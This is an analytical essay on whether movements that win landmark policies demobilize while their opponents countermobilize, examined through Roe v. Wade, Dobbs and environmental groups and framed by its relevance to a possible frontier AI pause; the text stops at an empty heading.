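# Winner demobilization and loser countermobilization after landmark policy victories

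## What the pattern claims and what would count as evidence

Winner demobilization and loser countermobilization are two parts of a pattern that political scientists and activists often see in the aftermath of major political victories. A movement wins a law, a court ruling or a referendum after years of campaigning. Its supporters think the matter is settled, stop giving money and gradually leave. The defeated side recruits members, raises funds and, over years or decades, weakens or reverses the victory. The usual example is *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision in which the US Supreme Court found a constitutional right to abortion. The court overturned it in 2022. The pattern matters to people who want governments to halt the most advanced AI development, because a halt would also create winners and losers.

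In *Mobilizing Against Backlash*, a study of fundraising letters from both sides of the abortion conflict, Shames (2005) wrote of presidential elections that "winning, in these cases, often meant losing money and members." The National Organization for Women (NOW), a feminist group, told its members that donations had dropped sharply after Bill Clinton won in 1992, and groups opposed to abortion had complained of the same thing after Ronald Reagan's victories. Shames suggested that court rulings work in the same way, which is a reasonable guess, but the letters do not test it.

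A landmark policy victory is a law, ruling or vote that settles a long contest in one side's favor and changes the legal status quo. The winners are the organized supporters of the new policy and the losers are its organized or potential opponents, regardless of which side was right.

### Four claims in one story

The familiar story combines four claims:

1. Winners reduce their effort after the victory.
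2. Losers increase theirs.
3. The victory causes both changes.
4. The changes cause the reversal or erosion of the policy.

Reversal ends a policy formally, as when a legislature repeals a law. Erosion leaves the policy in force but reduces its reach, funding or enforcement.

To separate the claims, suppose a parliament passes a landmark law at the end of year 0 and repeals it at the end of year 4. Two groups have fought over the law, and their membership, in thousands, is as follows.

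| Year | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 70 | 80 | 90 | 100 | 90 | 80 | 70 | 60 |
| Opponents | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |

After the law passed, the supporters lost 40,000 members and the opponents gained 40,000, so the winners relaxed and the losers organized. These changes don't establish that the law caused either outcome. The opponents gained 10,000 members a year both before and after the law, so their growth rate didn't change when it passed. The supporters' membership did begin to fall at that point, but a quarrel among their leaders in year 1 might have caused the decline.

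Small changes to the table separate the claims further. If the opponents stay at 40,000 from year 0 onward, the winners still relax, although nobody is organizing against them. If the supporters stay at 100,000 instead, the losers organize against a group as strong as ever. The law can even have large effects when neither number changes. Without it, the supporters might have grown to 140,000 by year 4, and the opponents, who had been shrinking by 10,000 a year, might have disappeared. If winning kept the supporters at 100,000 and defeat kept the opponents at 40,000, the law made a difference of 40,000 members on each side by year 4.

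The claim about reversal partly depends on the others, since it requires a change in at least one group. But the law need not have caused that change. For example, a religious revival that began before year 0 could have brought the opponents new members, who then elected the parliament that repealed the law. The law could also have caused every change in the table without any of those changes contributing to the repeal. A banking crisis might have brought down the government, and its successor might have given up the law in a deal with a coalition partner.

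### Demobilization, backlash and related terms

Scholars disagree on what must decline for a movement to demobilize. In 1978, the sociologist Charles Tilly defined demobilization as a decline in a group's resources or in its collective control over them, a definition that *Rethinking demobilisation* (Zeller, 2020) treats as typical. *The Demobilization of the Protest Campaigns* (Demirel-Pegg, 2017) uses a later definition, in which collective action shrinks in scale and scope and eventually ends. For either side of a policy fight, a usable definition is a fall in members, money, volunteers or political activity.

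A movement can change tactics without demobilizing. If it stops marching and hires lawyers, it has fewer marchers but may have more money. Scholars call this shift professionalization, or institutionalization when the movement becomes a regular participant in lobbying and elections, and they often confuse it with decline. Goldstone (2004) quotes the political scientist Mary Fainsod Katzenstein's remark that students of movements "commonly associate institutionalization with demobilization". Before 1973, the American abortion rights movement lacked strong organizations and relied on the energy of diverse activists, according to *Movement and Countermovement Mobilization in the US Abortion Conflict*. *Organizational Dominance and its Consequences* (2012) treats the movement as the typical case of professionalization, a trend that helped movements survive but coincided with less tactical invention.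 Fewer demonstrations by such a movement would be weak evidence that its supporters had become inactive.

Countermobilization is organizing by opponents of a policy or movement in response to its success or expected success. It is called anticipatory countermobilization when the other side has not yet won. Both differ from a change in public opinion, but "backlash" can refer to either the organizing or the change in opinion. *Backlash Politics in America's Disunited and Polarized State* (Patashnik 2022) uses the word for any widely noticed resistance to an actual or attempted policy change, including spontaneous protest and campaigns that leaders organize. *Opinion Backlash and Public Attitudes* (Bishin, Hayes and colleagues 2016) reserves it for "a large, negative, and enduring shift in opinion", and its experiments on gay rights, designed to provoke such a shift, found none.

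A vote in Iowa shows how far public opinion and organized opposition can differ. In 2009 the state's Supreme Court struck down a ban on same-sex marriage. In 2010 voters removed three of the justices, the first to lose such a vote in the 48 years Iowa had held them, and newspapers called the result a backlash. *Elite Mobilization* (2019) tests that description by examining the campaign's accounts. It reasons that an angry public would give many small sums from inside the state. Six contributions totaling $990,851 financed the effort to unseat the justices, and only about 18 percent of the money came from within Iowa, compared with almost 62 percent in similar contests elsewhere between 2010 and 2014. Only about 27 percent of the public agreed with the ruling, so organizers could win by turning out people who already disliked it. One weakness of the test is that broad anger could have decided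 the election with little effect on the accounts, because voting is free and few people give money to any campaign about judges.

In a review of Patashnik's book *Countermobilization*, SoRelle (2025) objects that his broad definition includes ordinary interest-group politics, such as patients protesting about the cost of their health plans. SoRelle would reserve the term for reactions to a loss of status. For testing the pattern, the exact boundary matters less than recording what people think and what groups do separately. "Backlash" can then refer to any strong adverse reaction, as long as the writer specifies whether it appeared in opinion, in organization or in both.

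Policy feedback is the effect of an enacted policy on later politics, through the groups it strengthens, weakens or provokes. Patashnik argues that because feedback research developed around programs that created their own defenders, such as Social Security, the US public pension system, scholars paid too little attention to policies that energize their enemies. Concentrated interests are large stakes for a few people, and diffuse interests are small stakes for many. For example, a fishing ban may put a few hundred crews out of work while slightly benefiting millions of consumers. A reference point is the situation people compare an outcome with when they judge it a gain or a loss. Someone who grew up with a legal right will probably see its repeal as a loss, while an older opponent may see it as a return to normal.

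### American institutions in brief

Most of the evidence comes from the United States, where a group that loses in one place can usually try another. Each state has its own legislature, with wide powers over criminal law, health, education and business. Opponents of a national policy can therefore seek state laws that restrict it, and opponents of a state policy can campaign in other states before they adopt it.

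Under judicial review, courts can strike down laws that conflict with the constitution. When the Supreme Court bases a decision on the federal Constitution, no ordinary law can undo it. Opponents need either a constitutional amendment, which normally takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, or a later Supreme Court willing to overrule the decision. Presidents nominate the justices and the Senate confirms them, so elections change the court slowly. Judges in many states face voters directly. The Iowa vote was a retention election, in which voters decide whether a sitting judge stays.

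The United States has no national referendum, but about half the states allow ballot measures, in which citizens collect signatures to put a proposed law or state constitutional amendment to a popular vote. Super PACs are one of the main channels for money in all these contests. They are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. A few rich donors can fund a super PAC that has no members.

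### Measures and their gaps

Membership is the most direct measure of a side's strength, but groups define a member differently, and some people never join. *Organizational Dominance and its Consequences* describes the American antiabortion movement as characterized by lone activists, whom a membership count would leave out. Revenue can overstate how many people support a side, since the Iowa campaign raised nearly a million dollars from six contributions. The figures also tend to come from interested parties. NOW reported its fall in donations in fundraising letters, where a slump gives readers a reason to donate.

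Turnout and vote totals include people who never join or donate, but they are also affected by everything else on the ballot. In Iowa the judges' names were on the back of the ballot, and campaigners on both sides had to remind people to turn it over, so the number of votes cast on the judges partly reflects who received the reminder.

Bills and lawsuits are easy to count, but their value as evidence can be overrated. A single legislator can introduce a bill that has no prospect of passing. Greenhouse and Siegel (2011) note in *Before (and After) Roe v. Wade* that members of Congress regularly proposed constitutional amendments to overturn *Roe*. None became part of the Constitution. Bills that pass are better evidence of power, though passage depends heavily on which party controls the legislature. A lawsuit needs only one plaintiff and one willing lawyer, and a ruling may take years. If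 the number of suits falls, the losers may have given up, or they may have found a friendlier legislature.

Opinion polls and newspaper archives fill some of these gaps. Shames is skeptical of both, because poll answers shift with the wording of the question and the average reflects moderate opinion, while most of the conflict comes from committed minorities. Patashnik counted 1,932 *New York Times* articles on domestic policy between 1960 and 2019 that mentioned "backlash". The highest yearly totals were 171 in 1964, 131 in 1966 and 102 in 2017. He offers the count as a rough indicator, which seems right, since it depends on how much journalists liked the word as well as on the events they covered.

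### Two traps

Opposition may have been growing before the victory. Greenhouse and Siegel point out that the American Catholic bishops set up a national organization to block abortion reform by 1967, almost six years before *Roe*, as state after state considered changing its law. Researchers who start counting opposition groups at the victory will attribute to it growth that was already under way. They can avoid this error by collecting several years of earlier figures and checking whether the rate of growth changed.

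Even that comparison needs care, because opposition growth before a victory does not prove that the victory made no difference. The growth might have stalled without it, and Greenhouse and Siegel do not contend that the earlier conflict caused the later one. If opponents organized because they expected to lose, part of the victory's effect came before the victory itself, and a before-and-after comparison will understate it. Movements also tend to win when they are unusually strong, and Demirel-Pegg observes that all protest campaigns eventually wind down, so membership is likely to fall somewhat after a victory regardless of how people feel about winning. It is more useful to compare winning campaigns with those that reached a similar peak and lost.

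The other mistake is choosing cases because they ended in reversal. Suppose opponents organize against 80 of 100 landmark laws, and legislatures repeal eight of the 80. Nobody organizes against the remaining 20, and legislatures repeal two of those. A historian who studies only the ten repealed laws will find organized opponents in eight and may conclude that organizing causes repeal. But the repeal rate is 10 percent whether or not opponents organize.

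Laws that survived quietly are easy to forget. Patashnik notes that conservatives made no effort to repeal Medicare, the public health insurance program for older Americans, after it was enacted in 1965, whereas the Affordable Care Act of 2010 faced a ten-year battle. His newspaper archive omits the quiet cases because it includes only articles about a backlash that somebody had already noticed. His book partly makes up for this, as SoRelle reports, with case studies of policy changes that provoked no backlash, including the government's bailout of savings and loan associations and the extension of welfare benefits to people with felony drug convictions.

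### What a frontier AI pause would be

A frontier AI pause would be an enforced halt or cap on developing AI models more capable than the strongest existing ones, which the industry calls "frontier" models. A company's promise to wait would not qualify, because nobody could enforce it. Neither would a rule that governs only the release of finished models, because companies could keep building stronger ones for their own use.

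No government has enacted such a pause as of early December 2026, though American politicians have proposed several measures close to one. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious federal bills on frontier AI, none of which has passed. The MONITOR Act would require a license before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closer to a pause because it would let CAISI, a federal testing body, limit how fast a developer's models gain in capability. Most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months.

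Other proposals differ in what they would stop and for how long. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Such a ban might still allow models somewhat stronger than today's. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits*, summarizing Axios). That would delay each step without capping capability. On December 7, California lawmakers introduced a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI (KTVU, 2026, *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills*).

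No one has won an AI pause yet, so there are no winners who could demobilize. Likely opponents of a pause include accelerationists, who think AI should advance as fast as possible and reject limits on principle. Anything they have done so far to prevent a pause is anticipatory countermobilization.

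## What happened after Roe v. Wade and after Dobbs

Opponents of abortion began organizing before *Roe v. Wade* was decided in 1973, much as the likely opponents of an AI pause have organized before any pause has been adopted. This complicates the usual story, in which abortion rights supporters stopped organizing after *Roe*, a new movement rose against them and the Supreme Court eventually overturned the decision. The conflict also offers a second test of the pattern. The Court overturned *Roe* in June 2022, in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, which made the antiabortion movement the winner and the abortion rights movement the loser.

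### Opposition before 1973

In the early 1960s almost every state banned abortion except to save the woman's life. Between 1967 and 1970, twelve states adopted versions of a model law from the American Law Institute, which drafts statutes for legislatures to copy. The model law let a medical committee approve an abortion for reasons such as the woman's health, rape or likely birth defects. In 1970 Alaska, Hawaii, New York and Washington went further and allowed abortion without restriction early in pregnancy.

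The Catholic Church fought these laws in state after state. Greenhouse and Siegel recount that in February 1967, congregations in most of New York's 1,700 Catholic churches heard a pastoral letter against a reform bill. Two months later the American bishops voted $50,000 for the first year of a national effort, explaining that the number of states with reform campaigns had risen from 12 to 31 since the previous September. The bishops were responding to defeats they expected, which makes this a clear case of anticipatory countermobilization.

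The opposition to abortion reform was also succeeding. Legislatures stopped passing reforms after 1970, and attempts failed in twelve states over the next two years. In Michigan, the opposition in early 1970 consisted of the Catholic lobbying office and a handful of doctors, ministers and lawyers. By 1972 it could spend $250,000 on radio and television advertising, and it defeated a reform measure at the polls despite broad public support. New York's legislature voted in 1972 to repeal the abortion law it had passed two years earlier, and only Governor Nelson Rockefeller's veto saved the law. New York thus nearly went from victory to reversal before the Supreme Court decided Roe.

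Whether the National Right to Life Committee, which became the leading antiabortion organization, counts as a response to *Roe* depends on the starting date used. An encyclopedia entry, *National Right to Life Committee*, dates its founding to 1973, after *Roe*. Women and Social Movements' *National Right to Life Committee* gives 1968 and reports that about 250 state and local groups had affiliated by mid-1972. Greenhouse and Siegel trace its first funding to the bishops' decision of 1967 and its first formal meeting to 1970. A statement among the 1973 papers in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library says the committee had kept a small Washington office in donated space since 1969.

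These dates are less contradictory than they look, because 1973 is the year the committee separated from the Church and incorporated as a legal entity. Counting from that year credits *Roe* with creating a network that already existed. The same papers include a manual for starting a local committee, which recommends recruiting six or eight people and estimates initial expenses at fifty dollars. Its stated purpose is to resist the loosening of state abortion laws, so it probably dates from before *Roe* made most of those laws unenforceable.

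### What Roe changed

The best evidence on timing is a letter that James McHugh, the priest who had built the national network for the bishops, wrote six weeks after Roe (copy in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library). McHugh reminded the committee's directors that at a meeting in December 1972, the month before the ruling, they had planned to expand its activities. He added that the need for a constitutional amendment had "generated a new urgency", and that planning sessions, regional meetings and conference calls were under way. The directors were about to consider a plan that put the amendment ahead of everything else.

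*Roe* therefore changed the movement's goal and its timetable. Until January 1973, opponents defended existing laws one state at a time, often successfully. Afterward they had to change the Constitution, which required a national organization with much more money. Mildred Jefferson, a Boston doctor on the board, proposed funding it by charging each state group based on its membership. According to its own brochure, the committee had affiliates in all fifty states, and several thousand representatives of state groups attended its formal launch in Detroit that June.

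Political Research Associates (2000), which is critical of the antiabortion movement, describes "a dramatic jump in membership" after Roe. That is plausible, but measuring how far the growth departed from the earlier trend would require annual membership figures from before and after 1973.

The ruling also reached people who had not been following the state campaigns. The sociologist Kristin Luker interviewed antiabortion activists for a 1984 book, and Shames quotes one who said the decision came "like a bolt out of the blue." Luker also recorded activists' dismay that the American public had not protested loudly. Shames thinks court rulings are especially likely to surprise people, because legislatures rarely reverse established policy so suddenly.

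Polls confirm that impression. In 1972, a Harris survey that Greenhouse and Siegel cite found that Americans opposed abortion in the first three months of pregnancy by 46 to 42 percent. By 1975, 54 percent approved of it. Other polls showed support rising or staying level. *Roe* provoked a minority who cared intensely to organize against it, while average opinion moved slightly in the winners' favor.

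### Did the Court cause the conflict?

Many lawyers and commentators hold the Supreme Court responsible for everything that followed *Roe*. In 1997 the legal historian Michael Klarman summarized what he called the conventional understanding of the case, that the decision "actually spawned a right-to-life opposition which did not previously exist". As the previous pages show, this claim is false if taken literally.

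More careful versions of the argument include a mechanism. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in 1992 that *Roe* had moved the question to the national level, where compromise is much harder. Other critics argue that the Court went further than the public wanted, or that it interrupted a series of state compromises that people would have accepted as legitimate. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein suggested that the ruling may have damaged the women's movement by "spurring opposition and demobilizing potential adherents."

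In *The Hollow Hope* (1991), the political scientist Gerald Rosenberg searched polls and newspapers for social change that famous rulings had produced, and found very little. As Shames summarizes this view, courts mostly ratify changes that are already happening. If Rosenberg and the backlash theorists are both right, litigation is a poor strategy, because a ruling does little for the winners and still provokes the losers.

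Shames instead studied committed activists, and found that groups on both sides were still using *Roe* to raise money in letters from 1980 to 1994. The letters are good evidence that *Roe* became a powerful symbol, but we can't learn much from them about whether it created the opposition, because the earliest date from seven years after the ruling.

Greenhouse and Siegel argue that party competition did more than the Court to escalate the conflict. In a Gallup poll in the summer of 1972, 68 percent of Republicans and 59 percent of Democrats thought abortion should be a decision for a woman and her doctor. Yet Republican strategists were already urging President Richard Nixon to attack abortion to win Catholic voters from the Democrats. His supporters called his opponent, George McGovern, the candidate of "amnesty, abortion and acid", which linked abortion to draft evasion and drugs.

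The Watergate scandal interrupted this effort, and the parties divided over abortion only later. No senator asked John Paul Stevens about *Roe* at his Supreme Court confirmation hearing, nearly three years after the decision. Republicans in Congress began voting against abortion at a higher rate than Democrats only in 1979, and the difference appeared among voters only in the late 1980s. The Southern Baptists, the country's largest Protestant denomination, accepted abortion in limited circumstances in 1971, reaffirmed that position in 1974 and did not endorse a constitutional ban until 1980.

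*Roe* may not have brought conservative Protestants into politics. Paul Weyrich, an organizer who helped recruit them, said he had tried to interest them in abortion and failed. In his account, they mobilized when the tax authorities threatened the exemptions of Christian schools that did not admit Black students. Weyrich was describing his own role years later, though an associate of the preacher Jerry Falwell remembered it similarly. In *Bridging the Great Divide*, Inniss accepts that *Roe* was not the starting point but thinks Greenhouse and Siegel give too little attention to race and class. Republican strategists were courting many of the same working-class Catholics and white Southerners by appealing to their resentment of Black civil rights gains.

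The long delay is strong evidence against the claim that *Roe* polarized the parties by itself. It is weaker evidence against the claim that *Roe* strengthened the antiabortion movement, since a movement may need years to win over a party. The legal historian Mary Ziegler separates these two effects. Writing about her book *After Roe* on the Legal History Blog, she says she once believed the ruling had led inevitably to today's culture wars, but her research convinced her that compromise on abortion itself had looked impossible before the Court intervened. The movement did grow larger and more sophisticated in response to *Roe*. It wanted a constitutional amendment above all, so its members supported whichever party endorsed one, and Ronald Reagan's Republicans did.

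Ziegler also found that, in the decade after *Roe*, influential activists on both sides still looked for common ground on related questions such as pregnancy discrimination and welfare for teenage mothers. The two sides polarized over those questions later, as religious conservatives gained power in the Republican Party.

Her account fits the evidence best. Without *Roe*, the Church and its allies would probably have kept fighting in the states, where they had been winning since 1970. The ruling gave them one national target and a reason to bargain with presidential candidates.

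### What the winners did

The evidence that abortion rights supporters relaxed after 1973 is mostly recollection. *Abortion Social Movements and Mass Media* reports that advocates believed the Court had resolved the issue, and that many radical groups faded because legal abortion left less need for direct action. In a 1993 Los Angeles Times article, *Pro-Choice Camp Still in Shock, but Ready to Act*, Joyce Cunha, who ran an abortion rights group in Boston, recalled, "After Roe, we lost our momentum," and a spokeswoman for NARAL, the main abortion rights lobby, spoke of complacency. Both women were trying to stop their supporters from relaxing again, so they had a reason to make the earlier lapse sound serious.

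The abortion rights organizations survived. Activists had founded NARAL in 1969 to repeal abortion laws. After the Court struck those laws down, the group stayed open and renamed itself the National Abortion Rights Action League. It expanded its federal lobbying in 1975, according to the *History* published by Reproductive Freedom for All, as the group is now called. The sociologist Suzanne Staggenborg, in *Movement and Countermovement Mobilization in the US Abortion Conflict*, accepts that mobilizing was harder after such a decisive victory, but argues that the movement lasted because its opponents kept giving it new threats to respond to. When Congress cut off federal funding for abortions, reproductive rights groups campaigned to restore it. Local volunteers defended clinics when protesters from Operation Rescue blockaded them in the late 1980s.

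NARAL's growth supports her argument. Facing South's *NARAL's New Way* (1984) reported that the group had mobilized some 170,000 people in the three years beginning shortly after Reagan's election, and that it had grown as its opponents became more strident. A larger jump came in 1989 with *Webster v. Reproductive Health Services*, a case about a Missouri law that restricted the use of public money and buildings for abortions. Antiabortion activists had helped write the law, according to EBSCO, and observers expected a showdown over *Roe*. The Court let important restrictions stand. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that by November, NARAL's membership had risen from about 200,000 to 350,000 in a year and its budget had more than doubled to $9 million.

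In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), the Court declined to overturn *Roe* but allowed restrictions such as a 24-hour waiting period, provided they did not place an "undue burden" on women. Both movements promptly announced that they had lost. Staggenborg takes this as a sign that they knew how effective threats are for recruiting supporters.

The slump that followed a few months later is much better documented than the one after *Roe*. Bill Clinton, who supported abortion rights, won the presidency in November 1992. In Los Angeles, attendance at one abortion rights campaign's meetings began to fall straight after the election. In *Twenty-Four Years After Roe*, Michelman (1997), then NARAL's president, told journalists that after Clinton's victory "our resources sagged. Theirs overflowed." Two days after Clinton took office, a record antiabortion crowd, which Lawton put at 150,000, marched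 in Washington. Religious conservatives saw his positions as a way to rally new members, according to the Los Angeles Times (1993).

The abortion rights lobby's 2004 rally in Washington was its first there in twelve years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Groups to Gather for Abortion Rights Rally* (2004). By then, abortion opponents held the White House and both houses of Congress. More than a million people attended the rally.

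An election produced that slump, almost twenty years after the Court's landmark ruling. Supporters of abortion rights seem to have responded to the level of danger, which fell when Clinton won and rose again under his successor. Their opponents behaved similarly. In 1993 the antiabortion side won a House vote to keep the ban on federal funding for abortion. AFA Journal's *Pro-life grass roots movement shows surprising strength in Congress* then reported worries that antiabortion grassroots lobbying had slackened just as the fight moved to the Senate, where abortion rights groups were doing all they could.

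The surviving figures for the two main organizations are patchy.

| Date | Organization | Size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1972 | National Right to Life Committee | About 250 affiliated groups | Women and Social Movements |
| Undated, after 1973 | National Right to Life Committee | 7 million members, 3,000 chapters, budget above $9 million | *National Right to Life Committee* |
| About 1981 to 1984 | NARAL | Some 170,000 people mobilized | Facing South |
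| Start of 1989 | NARAL | About 200,000 members | Los Angeles Times |
| November 1989 | NARAL | 350,000 members, budget of $9 million | Los Angeles Times |

The antiabortion group evidently counted members much more loosely than NARAL did. It reported twenty times as many members, but its budget was about $1.30 per member, against about $26 for NARAL, and its newsletter had a circulation of only 135,000, or one copy for every 52 members. The two groups' total budgets, which are easier to compare, were roughly equal, although the figures may come from different years.

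### From erosion to reversal

The antiabortion movement most wanted a constitutional amendment to overturn *Roe*, but Congress never sent one to the states. Its first major success was the Hyde Amendment of 1976, which stopped Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, from paying for most abortions.

The winners' response to Roe does not look much like demobilization. *What the Pro-Choice Movement Can Learn From Those Who Overturned Roe* (Littlefield 2026) describes notes from a meeting in January 1981, six days before Reagan's inauguration. Leaders of NARAL, Planned Parenthood and other national organizations agreed to keep the issue of poor women's access alive, but decided that fighting a constitutional ban "must take precedence for the time being." Faye Wattleton, then the head of Planned Parenthood, told Littlefield that the movement never completely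 gave up fighting the Hyde Amendment. But restrictions on access accumulated while its leaders put defending the legal right first. A movement can lose ground this way while its membership grows.

Ziegler (2015), in *Identity Contests*, describes how antiabortion attorneys in Chicago meanwhile adopted a slower legal strategy. They stopped attacking *Roe* directly and nominally accepted it as a precedent, while defending restrictions that would undermine it. As the Supreme Court began to uphold some of these restrictions, movement leaders prioritized bills that it was likely to accept. The strategy also shifted influence within the movement from people who thought that a right to life implied more help for poor mothers to conservatives who shared the movement's hostility to the Court.

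By 1996, state legislators were introducing 220 bills a year to restrict abortion, according to Michelman. NARAL later concluded that women's reproductive rights were more restricted than in 1973, The American Prospect reported. Shortly before *Dobbs*, National Right to Life credited its "decades-long strategy" of state laws with bringing the question back to the Supreme Court. Although the group was describing its own work, the description is fair, because *Dobbs* began as a dispute over one such law, a Mississippi ban on abortion after 15 weeks.

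A test case can't overturn a precedent without willing judges. In 1992 Republican presidents had appointed eight of the nine justices, and the Court still upheld the core of *Roe*. Politics Outdoors' *What Wins Look Like*, which the sociologist David Meyer wrote after a draft of the *Dobbs* opinion leaked in May 2022, stresses the role of luck in the final step. Republican senators refused to consider a Democratic nominee to the Court in 2016. Donald Trump then won the presidency while losing the popular vote, and filled three seats. Meyer calls this good fortune for "a persistent and opportunistic movement". That description seems right, because the movement had persisted until opposition to *Roe* was a condition of winning the Republican nomination, and when the vacancies came, a president who owed the movement a great deal filled them.

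It is hard to identify a point at which complacency among supporters caused the abortion rights movement to lose *Roe*. The movement's best-documented slump came in 1993, nearly three decades before *Dobbs*. While Trump was appointing justices, huge women's marches took place and young activists defended clinics. Complacency may have kept some supporters home in the 2016 election, which was close enough for small effects to matter, but nobody can separate that effect from everything else that influenced the vote that year.

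The evidence supports the claim that the losers organized, but only partly supports the claim that the winners demobilized, since supporters drifted away when they felt safe and returned when they felt threatened. *Roe* accelerated an opposition that was already growing and redirected it toward national politics, so it caused less of the countermobilization than the usual account suggests. The losers' organizing was probably necessary for overturning *Roe*, but so were a party realignment and well-timed Supreme Court vacancies, and the winners' relaxation explains little of the outcome.

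### Dobbs with the roles exchanged

The abortion rights movement was already active when it lost. Annual women's marches had begun in 2017, and the leaked draft opinion gave supporters seven weeks' notice of the ruling. Although some of what they did after *Dobbs* would have happened anyway, they responded quickly.

Kansas was the first state to vote on abortion after *Dobbs*, on August 2, 2022, less than six weeks after the ruling. The proposed amendment would have removed the protection for abortion from the state constitution. About 59 percent of voters rejected it, in a state that Trump had carried by almost 15 points in 2020. The legislature had scheduled the vote in early 2021, so both campaigns had been preparing for months. Many people had expected a close result, and *Dobbs* seems to be why the amendment lost by so much.

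That November, California, Michigan and Vermont added abortion rights to their constitutions, and Kentucky rejected an amendment similar to the one in Kansas. Ohio added abortion rights to its constitution in 2023. Staggenborg describes how a coalition of diverse groups there knocked on 200,000 doors to collect signatures and made more than 700,000 telephone calls, aiming its arguments at moderates and Republicans as well as its own supporters.

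After an unbroken run of wins in 2022 and 2023, abortion-rights campaigners had more mixed results in 2024. Ten states voted on measures to protect abortion rights, and seven passed them. In Florida 57 percent voted in favor, but the state requires 60 percent. Voters in Nebraska and South Dakota rejected theirs. A simpler explanation for the three defeats than fading energy is that campaigners had started in the easier states, and the remaining ones had more conservative voters or higher thresholds.

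Public opinion also moved toward the losers. In polls that Staggenborg cites, support for legal abortion had grown since *Dobbs*, and more Democrats than Republicans now treated abortion as a litmus test for candidates. This shift is significant because having supporters who would vote on abortion alone had been one of the antiabortion movement's main assets since the early 1970s. Observers said the issue helped Democrats keep the Senate in 2022.

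But voters who support abortion rights don't necessarily vote for politicians who do. In 2024 Arizona, Missouri, Montana and Nevada all approved abortion rights measures and voted for Trump, who had appointed three of the justices behind *Dobbs*. Ballot measures may even make this easier, because someone who has just protected abortion in their own state has less reason to change parties over it.

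Money seems to have risen and fallen with attention, although the evidence is thin. InfluenceWatch's *Reproductive Freedom for All (formerly NARAL Pro-Choice America)*, a profile by a conservative watchdog, gives the group's revenue as $17.2 million in 2022 and $11.6 million in 2023, a fall of about a third that left the group spending more than it took in. The comparison exaggerates the loss of enthusiasm, since 2022 was an election year and political groups usually raise less in the year after one. NARAL's 1989 budget of $9 million was worth about $21 million in 2022 dollars, more than the group's 2022 revenue, so the threat to *Roe* may have brought in more money than its overthrow did. Donors in 2022 also had many more places to give, including local funds that pay for abortions.

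Planned Parenthood's difficulties should not count as demobilization. Littlefield reports that by February 2026 the organization had lost hundreds of millions of dollars in federal funding and closed about 50 clinics within a year. The government withdrew that money, so the losses are weak evidence of how many people support Planned Parenthood.

Since *Dobbs*, abortion rights supporters have had the most success outside their movement's established groups. Legal strategists promoted "shield laws", which protect doctors who mail abortion pills from states where abortion is legal to patients in states where it isn't. Several large organizations, including Planned Parenthood, advised against the idea. According to Littlefield, the number of abortions in the country has risen every year since the ruling, largely because of these laws. The state bans remain in force, but they stop fewer abortions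 than lawmakers intended. Abortion rights supporters have begun to weaken *Dobbs* without reversing it, much as their opponents once weakened *Roe*.

The winners of *Dobbs* stayed active after the ruling, and within months legislators had banned abortion in many states. But the movement had achieved the goal that had united it for half a century, and its members disagreed about what to pursue next. At the first March for Life after the ruling, in January 2023, some activists wanted to concentrate on state bans, while others wanted to stop women from traveling for abortions or to eliminate abortion pills. A more liberal group hoped to expand support for families. Some elected allies also became less supportive of bans once they had real consequences. In 2024, two Republican legislators in Arizona joined Democrats in repealing an abortion ban from 1864.

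This isn't demobilization, but divided winners may still be easier to beat because they can't concentrate on one campaign. The losers also disagreed among themselves, including over how to word ballot measures, but for the moment their task was simpler.

### A surge and a lasting organization

People who join a movement in anger may leave when the anger passes. NARAL gained about 150,000 members in 1989, but within four years its resources were shrinking. The antiabortion movement also depended on alarm, but it had the support of Catholic parishes, which met every Sunday regardless of public concern about abortion. Greenhouse and Siegel cite the historian Michael Cuneo, who found that the Catholic Church gave local groups meeting rooms, office equipment, a constant supply of recruits and free publicity from the pulpit.

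The abortion rights movement had less of this and relied more on paid staff. According to 49th Shelf's summary of her book on the movement, Staggenborg attributes its survival after 1973 to professional leadership and formal organization, combined with threats from opponents and grassroots support. Professional staff can keep an office open between crises, but they can't replace volunteers when a campaign needs thousands of them. After *Dobbs*, NARAL tried to address this by training volunteer-led councils to recruit members and host events, and by starting a youth program in Michigan.

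Staggenborg observes that threats help a movement recruit, but that it also needs victories to keep going. Opponents of *Roe* could not get the constitutional amendment they wanted, but the Hyde Amendment and a long series of state restrictions regularly showed members that their work mattered. State ballot measures have done the same for abortion rights supporters since 2022, but not every state lets citizens propose them, and fewer winnable ones remain.

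Some of those victories already need defending. Nevada requires voters to approve a constitutional amendment at two successive general elections, so the amendment that won there in 2024 had to return to the ballot in November 2026. Missouri's legislature responded to the 2024 vote by scheduling a vote to repeal that state's amendment, also in November 2026. Abortion rights supporters in both states had to rebuild a statewide campaign within two years, without the shock of a new ruling to help them.

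Staggenborg doubts whether abortion-rights supporters can keep this up for decades, as their opponents did. It is too early to know. Four years after *Roe*, in early 1977, the antiabortion movement had won the Hyde Amendment and little else at the national level. Republicans in Congress were still divided over abortion, and the Southern Baptists had not yet endorsed a constitutional ban.

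## Why winners stand down

The American environmental movement slumped after Bill Clinton's election, as abortion rights groups did. Environmentalists had an ally in the White House for the first time in over a decade, but by September 1994 the Sierra Club was in its worst financial position in 20 years, and Greenpeace had lost nearly a million of the 2.5 million members it had in 1990. "In all my years I have never before seen such apathy," one Sierra Club veteran said in the Los Angeles Times' *Environmental Movement Struggling as Clout Fades* (1994). Fund-raisers blamed the recession and public worries about crime and financial security. Others thought the movement had succeeded so well that people no longer saw a need for it.

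Winners can stand down for several of these reasons at once. Each reason leaves different evidence, so researchers can partly separate them.

### The goal looks achieved

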